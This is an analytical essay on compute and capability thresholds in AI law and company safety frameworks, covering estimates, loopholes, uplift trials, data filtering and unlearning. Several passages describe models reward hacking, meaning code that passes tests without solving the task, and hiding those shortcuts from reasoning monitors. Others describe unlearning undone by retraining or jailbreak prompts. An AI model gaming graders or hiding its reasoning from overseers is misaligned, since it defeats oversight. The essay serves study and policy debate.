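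MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that New York's RAISE Act originally covered only models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Under a March 2026 amendment, a company counts as a "large" developer based on its revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so it cannot avoid that status by redesigning its model.

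South Korea may not rely on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice that combined the compute threshold with other risk-based criteria.

### Estimating the operations

For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the model trains. For each token, the model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for those P is the number of active parameters.

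With 100 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens give

6 × (100 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 9 × 10²⁴

and 17 trillion give 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the EU line. The most this model could train on without crossing is about 16.7 trillion.

A developer who treats the line as a training constraint has to

minimize L(P, D) subject to 6 × P × D ≤ 10²⁵

where L is the model's prediction error. The feasible set also includes a model with 50 billion parameters and 33 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens.

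How much performance a developer loses by staying below the threshold depends on the size of the run it had planned. Suppose each doubling of compute removes 10% of the avoidable error, roughly in line with published scaling laws. Cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10²⁵ to 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations then increases that error by only about 3%, while cutting one from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ increases it by about 40%. Developers whose planned runs are slightly above the threshold therefore have the most reason to stay below it.

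A second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For example, 10,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second each, running at 40% of that speed, perform 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. Outsiders with hardware records can also use this method. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, discusses using such measurements to verify the training runs that developers declare and to find undeclared ones.

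The European Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%, so a reported 9 × 10²⁴ could actually be as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵. To be sure of staying below the threshold despite an error of that size, a developer needs an estimate of no more than 7.7 × 10²⁴. This margin resembles the one an employer needs above a ratio of 0.80, except that the uncertainty comes from the developer's own accounting and better records can reduce it. The developer must also monitor actual compute use during training and notify the Commission if the total is going to cross the threshold.

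### What the total includes

The formula covers only the main training run, whereas the EU's total generally includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities before deployment. That total includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, and generating synthetic training data that the developer keeps private, including any data it discards.

Suppose the model with a count of 9 × 10²⁴ operations was trained partly on text generated by a larger model with 500 billion active parameters. Generating each token takes about two operations per active parameter, because the larger model isn't being trained. It generated 1.5 trillion tokens, and the developer used the best tenth. All 1.5 trillion count, adding 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so the total is 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the model exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold.

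The guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public text. Read literally, this exclusion would let the developer in the example get back below the threshold by publishing the data.

Developers can also leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, research that leads to a more efficient training method, and the training of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic can make a training run cheaper but does not reduce its operation count.

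If the original developer trains a model further after release, the new operations are added to the model's earlier total. Another company that modifies the model normally becomes legally responsible as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In that case, the modified model has systemic risk if the original did.

Under this rule, a company can modify a model enough to push it past the 10²⁵ threshold without normally becoming a provider. Suppose a company takes someone else's model, trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and adds 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.19 × 10²⁵, but the company has added less than a third of the original compute, so it does not normally become a provider. If the original developer had done the same training, its model would have crossed the threshold. With 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations, the company would become a provider and would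 also have to count the original compute, for a total of 1.21 × 10²⁵. The one-third test is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a smaller modification as significant.

If a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, and the model does not pose systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10²³ operations, the level at which the Commission generally starts to consider a model general-purpose. In the example, the company would become a provider after 3.3 × 10²² operations instead of 3 × 10²⁴, a limit about 90 times lower. Developers who publish their training compute therefore make it much easier for other companies to build on their models.

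### Getting more from less training

Training compute is expensive, so developers try to reduce it whether or not a law counts it. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a large model with 400 billion active parameters used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. It then generates 2 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens used to train a model with 30 billion parameters. Training the small model takes 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations and generating the tokens takes 1.6 × 10²⁴, so the small model's count is 4.3 × 10²⁴.

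The final guidelines exclude the 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations that went into training the larger model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues for counting such models and cites the Commission's earlier draft in support. The exclusion may not help a company that distils its own model, however, because another paragraph treats everything a developer builds from one large training run as the same model. That paragraph also mentions that distillation makes this boundary hard to draw. If the small model is legally part of the large one, the developer has the same duties for both, whatever the small model's own count.

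Better data can also lower the total. If careful filtering makes 10 trillion tokens as useful for training as 17 trillion, the 100-billion-parameter model needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations instead of 1.02 × 10²⁵. The filtering probably counts toward the total, since it contributes to the model's capabilities, but it adds little. A filter with a billion parameters could process 100 trillion tokens with 2 × 10²³ operations.

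Models can also use more computation after training, for example by writing out long reasoning before they answer or by attempting a problem several times. If a model solves a problem on 20% of attempts, and software can check the answer, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time. This computation does not add to the training count, but it can be large. A model with 100 billion parameters that writes 100,000 tokens per answer performs 2 × 10²⁵ operations over a billion answers, twice the EU threshold.

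Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek show how much these methods can achieve. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then trained R1, a version of the same base model, to reason at length. By the company's figures, this took about 5% as much chip time as training V3, and the score on a 2024 US mathematics competition rose from 39% to 80%.

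### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler make the main case for compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that models trained with more compute are generally more capable, and that training compute can be measured early and checked by outsiders. A regulator can learn about a model before it exists, whereas test results come only after much of the training is done. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold mostly exempts small companies.

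They want regulators to use the compute threshold as a first filter to identify which models need notification and closer examination. That examination would then determine the safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly calls compute "a very imperfect proxy for risk" and says it should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions.

Sara Hooker, who then led research at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Smaller models keep outperforming larger, older ones, and a fixed threshold misses gains from better data or from computation at the time of use. Hooker recommended a threshold that changes as the field does, combined with other measures of risk. Heim and Koessler replied that this criticism overlooks the purpose of the thresholds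 and misdescribes the laws that use them. But they also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures, so much of the disagreement is about how much to rely on compute thresholds in the meantime.

The evidence on efficiency supports Hooker's prediction that fixed thresholds quickly become outdated. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate had continued, a model that needed 10²⁵ operations at the end of 2023 would need about 4.4 × 10²³ at the end of 2026. Compute can fall even faster between individual models. Meta used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Five months later, DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most benchmarks with less than a tenth of the compute.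 General benchmarks do not measure dangerous abilities directly, but those abilities probably require less compute now too.

More models are also crossing the EU compute threshold. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models would probably cross it in the following months. Many of them will not be among the world's most advanced, so the threshold now covers models that fit the presumption poorly. Meanwhile, an efficient model such as R1 can stay below it.

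Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, so a model that reaches 2023 levels of ability with little compute is no longer a concern under that definition. A threshold for this purpose should rise as leading developers train larger models. But if the purpose is to cover any model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to train, because such a model doesn't become less dangerous when other models improve.

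A falling threshold would soon cover many models. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you’ve developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had counted at least 201 models above 10²³ operations and another 126 that might exceed that level. If regulators lowered the threshold to 4.4 × 10²³ to keep up with the efficiency trend, they would have many more models to examine, most of them probably harmless.

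Heim and Koessler's argument therefore works best for the most expensive new models, where a regulator wants early notice and the burden of a false alarm is modest. It is much weaker for cheaper models that match what leading models could do a few years earlier. Identifying the dangerous ones would require testing the models themselves.

### Looking for runs held below a line

A developer who can avoid new duties by giving up 3% in performance is clearly tempted to stop training below the threshold. It would be difficult to prove that any one developer stopped for this reason, since a training run can also end because money or data ran out. Economists look for similar behaviour in tax records by testing for "bunching", an excess of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold and a gap just beyond it.

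To test the EU's line, a researcher could count the models between 6.3 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations and those between 10²⁵ and 1.6 × 10²⁵. Each band spans a factor of about 1.6. The researcher could use the number of models further from the line to estimate how many to expect in each band. Suppose the estimate is eight. If 13 models fell below the line and three above, the researcher should be suspicious, because chance would put 13 or more of the 16 below it only about 1% of the time. Ten below and six above would be weak evidence, because chance would put ten or more below the line about 23% of the time.

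An excess below the threshold could also have an innocent cause, such as a preference for round budgets. The researcher should check whether the excess appeared only after the EU agreed on the threshold in December 2023, and whether similar excesses appear below numbers with no legal meaning.

Poor data may be a bigger obstacle. Many developers do not publish their training compute, and an outside estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two. A model that used 9 × 10²⁴ operations could then be estimated at anywhere from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵, and errors of that size would hide both the excess of models below the line and the gap above it. If developers report their own figures with a 30% tolerance, they could choose the lowest defensible estimate, so the reported totals might bunch below the line even if the true ones did not. Comparing those totals with hardware records would help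 to show whether developers had limited their training compute or only chosen low estimates.

Bunching just below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ is plausible, but the public figures mentioned here do not demonstrate it. Epoch AI's count of models above 10²³ does not show how many stopped just short of 10²⁵. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*, but a model that stayed below the threshold will normally be missing from it. Bertuzzi reported that a large number of models were about to cross the threshold, which suggests that it does not deter most developers who can afford to cross it, though a few could still be holding back.

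## Capability thresholds and what developers train for

Training compute is only a first filter, because two models trained with the same number of operations can differ greatly in what they can do. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's framework or a regulator requires stronger safeguards, such as better protection against theft or software that blocks dangerous requests. Most of these thresholds describe an effect in the real world, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Nobody can calculate that effect from a model's parameters, so the developer has to choose tests that stand in for it. If the developer trains the model to do badly on those tests, the scores may fall while the danger remains.

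### Thresholds in words

AI companies write most capability thresholds themselves. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compares the companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds that eight of them include conditions for halting development.

Some laws now rely on these frameworks. Under California's SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk, and must follow it. In the EU, developers can sign the 2025 Code of Practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories define their own "systemic risk tiers", which must be measurable, be based on capabilities, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The Code does not set a number for any tier.

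The table gives examples from the Code and from three company frameworks: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (last rewritten in April 2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Framework | Example of a threshold | What crossing it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using chemical or biological weapons | Protections against misuse and theft |
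| OpenAI, "High" | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known biological or chemical threat | No release until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google, "critical capability level" | Enough help with a weapon of mass destruction to cause severe additional harm | Stronger security and deployment safeguards |
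| EU Code of Practice | Tiers that each signatory defines | Safeguards that make the risk acceptable, with a safety margin |

None of these thresholds forbids a developer from building a model with the ability. The nearest equivalent was in Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, which committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped the unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. It still promises to delay a model in some cases, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

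Anthropic uses some numbers to describe its second weapons threshold, which covers models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new kind of weapon. According to the footnotes, the user might be a team with millions of dollars, the experts number perhaps in the hundreds, and the harm would be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. These figures make the scenario easier to picture, but they do not specify what test score would show that a model had reached the threshold.

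### From wording to cutoff

The release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how a company turns such wording into a number. Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the ordinary ones, ASL-2. The relevant threshold, significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds, was close to the first one in the table.

Anthropic first narrowed the question to biological weapons, which it considered the greatest concern. It then chose tasks to represent parts of an attacker's work. The *System card* for the two models lists tests of virology knowledge, questioning by experts, attempts to evade DNA order screening, and an uplift trial, which measures the extra help a model gives compared with the tools people already have.

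In the uplift trial, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while the others could also use a Claude model without its usual safeguards. Graders gave the internet group's plans an average score of 25%. The average was 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, or about 1.7 and 2.5 times the internet group's score.

Anthropic had decided that the risk was acceptable if this ratio was 2.8 or less, and significantly higher if it was 5 or more. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' tests, calls such cutoffs rule-out and rule-in thresholds. A result between them is inconclusive, so the company has to look at other evidence.

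Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, so Anthropic could have ruled out the dangerous ability based on this test alone. But the result was close to the cutoff, and the tests as a whole did not rule it out, so Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards. The agencies intended officials to use the four-fifths rule in a similar way.

A developer could have found with simple arithmetic that no model could reach the upper cutoff of 5. If the internet group scores 25%, even perfect plans from the other group would give a ratio of only 4. The ratio also depends on how well people do without help, just as the adverse impact ratio depends on how selective the employer is. Opus 4 added 38 percentage points, and the same gain would have given a ratio of 4.8 if the internet group had scored 10%.

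The trial was also too small to estimate the ratio precisely. Anthropic gave a range of 13 points either side of the averages for the internet and Opus 4 groups. If those ranges describe the uncertainty in the averages, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (50/38) or as high as 6.3 (76/12). Both extremes are unlikely, but the range between them includes both cutoffs.

A good plan is also not enough to produce a working weapon. OpenAI points out in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that access to laboratories and materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. Answering multiple-choice questions is even further from building a weapon. Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that models had gone from mostly below expert level in early 2023 to near-perfect scores on most public biology tests of this kind. A low score on an easy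 knowledge test is good evidence that a model is not dangerous, but a high score does not establish whether it is, and nearly every leading model now scores high.

### Margins without a formula

A developer wants to know when a model is approaching a threshold, so Google uses a lower "alert threshold." ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, quotes Google as saying that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold in cybersecurity but not the critical level, and that the company was continuing to apply safeguards. In an update to its post on the framework, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that from April 2026 it would also use "tracked capability levels" in some areas.

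Anthropic's original policy tried to quantify its safety margin by calling for tests that would give warning while the dangerous level was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as additional operations. In 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. No known formula predicts how quickly larger models will learn to design a weapon, whereas chance variation in selection rates can be calculated.

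Companies can instead create a margin by changing what they have to prove. OpenAI had rated its models up to GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity, then announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability. Acting when an ability can't be ruled out is more cautious than waiting for proof that a model has it. But the size of the margin depends on how much evidence a company requires to rule an ability out, and companies rarely state that requirement as a probability.

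### Less ability or more safeguards

In the notation used for hiring, a developer with a capability threshold has to

minimize L(θ) subject to A(θ) < c or S ≥ s

where A is the model's dangerous ability, c the threshold, S the strength of the safeguards and s the strength required above the threshold. The word "or" makes this different from the constraints on card fraud or chatbot refusals. It is closer to the choice that the 1978 Guidelines gave employers between raising their ratio and validating their test.

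Employers often chose to raise the ratio, but AI developers usually choose the safeguards, because the dangerous ability is hard to separate from abilities their customers want. OpenAI notes that the skills that could help someone make a weapon, such as predicting chemical reactions and guiding experiments, also drive scientific progress. A developer that removed these skills to stop attackers would also lose biologists as customers.

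Training a model to refuse dangerous questions counts as a safeguard but doesn't reduce what the model can do, since anyone who gets around the refusal can still reach the knowledge. Developers therefore often run capability tests on "helpful-only" versions that have not been trained to refuse. A Chinese chatbot could refuse 95% of forbidden questions and still be above a capability threshold.

Reducing the capability itself makes most sense for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A user can switch off outside filters and retrain the model to stop refusing requests, so the developer cannot rely on either safeguard.

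### Filtering the training data

The most direct way to keep a model from learning something is to remove it from the training data. The EU Code lists this kind of filtering as an example of a safeguard. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested how well it works for knowledge related to biological threats. They flagged documents containing terms from a list, then used a classifier to determine which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed for training.

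The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter. They tested the models on multiple-choice biology questions, after removing those a model could answer by spotting patterns, such as choosing the longest option. The unfiltered model got about 43% right and the most heavily filtered one about 35%. Guessing would get 25%. When the models had to complete an answer without seeing the options, filtering lowered the score from about 36% to 24%. The average on four tests of general ability stayed at about 56%.

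The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Earlier protections, added after training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information it receives later. When O'Brien and colleagues put the missing facts in the prompt, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use them. An attacker who has good documents may therefore still get help from a filtered model. The models they tested were also small by current standards, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

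Anthropic has also tried filtering pretraining data. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues reported that this lowered a model's score on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%, without a significant loss on ordinary tasks. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's margin above chance.

### Removing knowledge afterwards

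Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have also tried to remove knowledge from finished models, a process called unlearning. In *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), Nathaniel Li, Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced the standard test, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous information but not dangerous itself.

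They also proposed a method of removal called RMU. It adjusts a model's parameters to minimize

‖h(x_f) − c × u‖² + α × ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

Here h(x) is the pattern of internal activity that a text x produces in one layer of the model, and h₀(x) is the pattern in the original model. The first term pushes the activity for dangerous texts, x_f, towards a random pattern, c × u. The second keeps the activity for ordinary texts, x_r, close to the original. This is a penalty with a fixed weight α, not a constraint on the test score.

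The table compares the two approaches on biology questions.

| Method and model | Dangerous knowledge, before | After | General ability, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, 6.9 billion parameters | 43% | 35% | 56% | 56% |
| RMU, 7 billion parameters | 64% | 31% | 58% | 57% |
| RMU, 34 billion parameters | 75% | 31% | 73% | 71% |

The small losses in general ability are averages over many subjects. Li and colleagues found much larger drops in virology and computer security, where the questions are introductory and mostly harmless, so a medical student would notice the loss.

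Judged by test scores, removal works better than filtering. A rule that accepted any model scoring below 33% would pass both RMU models and fail the filtered one. But Jakub Łucki and colleagues found in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) that further training on ten unrelated examples restored most of the dangerous abilities that RMU appeared to have removed. Those examples could not have taught the model virology, so the knowledge must still have been in the model.

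Other removal methods have held up little better. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts a developer had tried to remove, then tested them on the rest. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy. Zora Che, Stephen Casper and colleagues reported in 2025 that they could undo the best removal methods of the time within 16 steps of further training.

The table shows that a cutoff on the score could favour the method that is easier to reverse. It does not compare the methods fairly, because the filtered and RMU models started from different scores and faced slightly different questions. Removal may still be useful in a model that people can use only through the developer's website, because they cannot retrain it freely. But Łucki and colleagues also recovered some of the knowledge without retraining, by adapting prompts used to get around refusals.

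At least one leading developer has tried to reduce a dangerous ability in a commercial model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with selectively reducing the model's cyber abilities. To measure the effect, Anthropic would need to train a second version in the same way but without the reduction, then try to restore the ability in both. Comparing the model's cyber scores with those of an earlier model would not isolate the effect, because other parts of the training also changed.

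### When the score falls and the ability stays

The difficulty with a test score is that it depends on how the tester asks. Let T(θ, e) be the score of a model with parameters θ when the tester uses method e, which might be a plain question, a cleverer prompt, a search tool or further training. The threshold is about the most that an attacker could get out of the model, so the condition the developer needs is

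max over e of T(θ, e) ≤ c

where e ranges over all the methods an attacker could afford. Training on the test usually enforces only T(θ, e₀) ≤ c, where e₀ is the plain question. A model can meet the second condition easily and fail the first, as the RMU models did.

A tester can never try every method, so the highest score found is a lower limit on the model's ability. Models can also score below their ability. Enforcing the full condition in training would take a great deal of computation, because the developer would have to search again for the best attack after every adjustment to the model.

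A more practical approach is to attack the finished model once, as hard as possible. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI had Eric Wallace and colleagues train a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. That version did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its High threshold. This is better evidence than a low score on the ordinary version, but it depends on OpenAI having tried as hard as a determined attacker would and having rated o3 correctly.

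### Google's accidental penalty

An accident at Google shows how training against a measure can make the measure less reliable. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check what a model is doing. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which it had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to this reasoning too. A shortcut means satisfying the software that grades the work without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

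Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the problem was getting worse.

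Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer took the model's reasoning into account. In that run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger runs. Dragan and Popa (2026) write in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the accident illustrates why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

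The penalty concerned a model's behaviour rather than a dangerous ability, but a developer who trained against a capability test would face the same problem. Testers read a model's reasoning to judge whether it failed a task because it lacked the knowledge or for some other reason. If training had taught the model to omit incriminating parts from its reasoning, testers could not rely on either the reasoning or the score.

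### Whether thresholds should be more numerical

Critics often complain that companies interpret the wording of their own frameworks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, calls the High threshold for cybersecurity "pretty vague" and says it is very unclear how much assurance about the safeguards would be enough. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that framework, welcomes the new capability levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

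Stating thresholds as numbers would make them harder to change unnoticed. Ramirez and colleagues' argument for constraints applies here too, since anyone can see a cutoff change from 2.8 to 3.5 but not a new reading of "significantly". Companies revise their thresholds often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026) lists changes to its thresholds for both AI research and new kinds of weapon. A company could also derive a capability threshold from an acceptable probability of catastrophe, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends, although estimates of such probabilities are still very uncertain.

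Anthropic argues for flexibility, saying in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong overall argument for safety instead. Experience with past tests supports this approach. A cutoff based on the biology questions of 2023 would be useless today because nearly every leading model would exceed it. Publishing a test and its cutoff also gives developers an exact target to train for. Anthropic admits, however, that its approach lets companies disagree about what counts as a good argument, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge. In February 2026, it also conceded that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

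That threshold is now the most numerical in Anthropic's policy. A model meets it if it can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also considers it met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, compute and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year. Doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, multiplying effective scale by 81 (9 × 9). Multiplying it by 18 would be a speed-up of only about a third. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the pace of progress and not the productivity of its researchers, which could double without doubling the pace.

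Applying the numerical threshold still required judgment. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for faster progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy covers expected progress as well as observed progress, but an outsider cannot check an expectation by repeating a test. Google had reported a month earlier that AI was not significantly accelerating its own research from end to end. Without a shared measure, nobody can tell how much the two companies' situations differ.

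On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the aim was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The policy leaves the company free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, so outsiders cannot infer from a pause which threshold, if any, a model has crossed.

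Numerical thresholds seem most useful when a developer sets them before seeing the results and does not train against the test. An uplift trial suits this better than a question bank because it measures what people achieve with the model, and each new trial can use new participants and tasks. The developer could register the thresholds, the number of participants and how much effort it will put into eliciting the capability, then let an outside group run the trial. It would still have to decide how to respond to a result of 2.5 when the threshold is 2.8, but it would have to explain that decision publicly.
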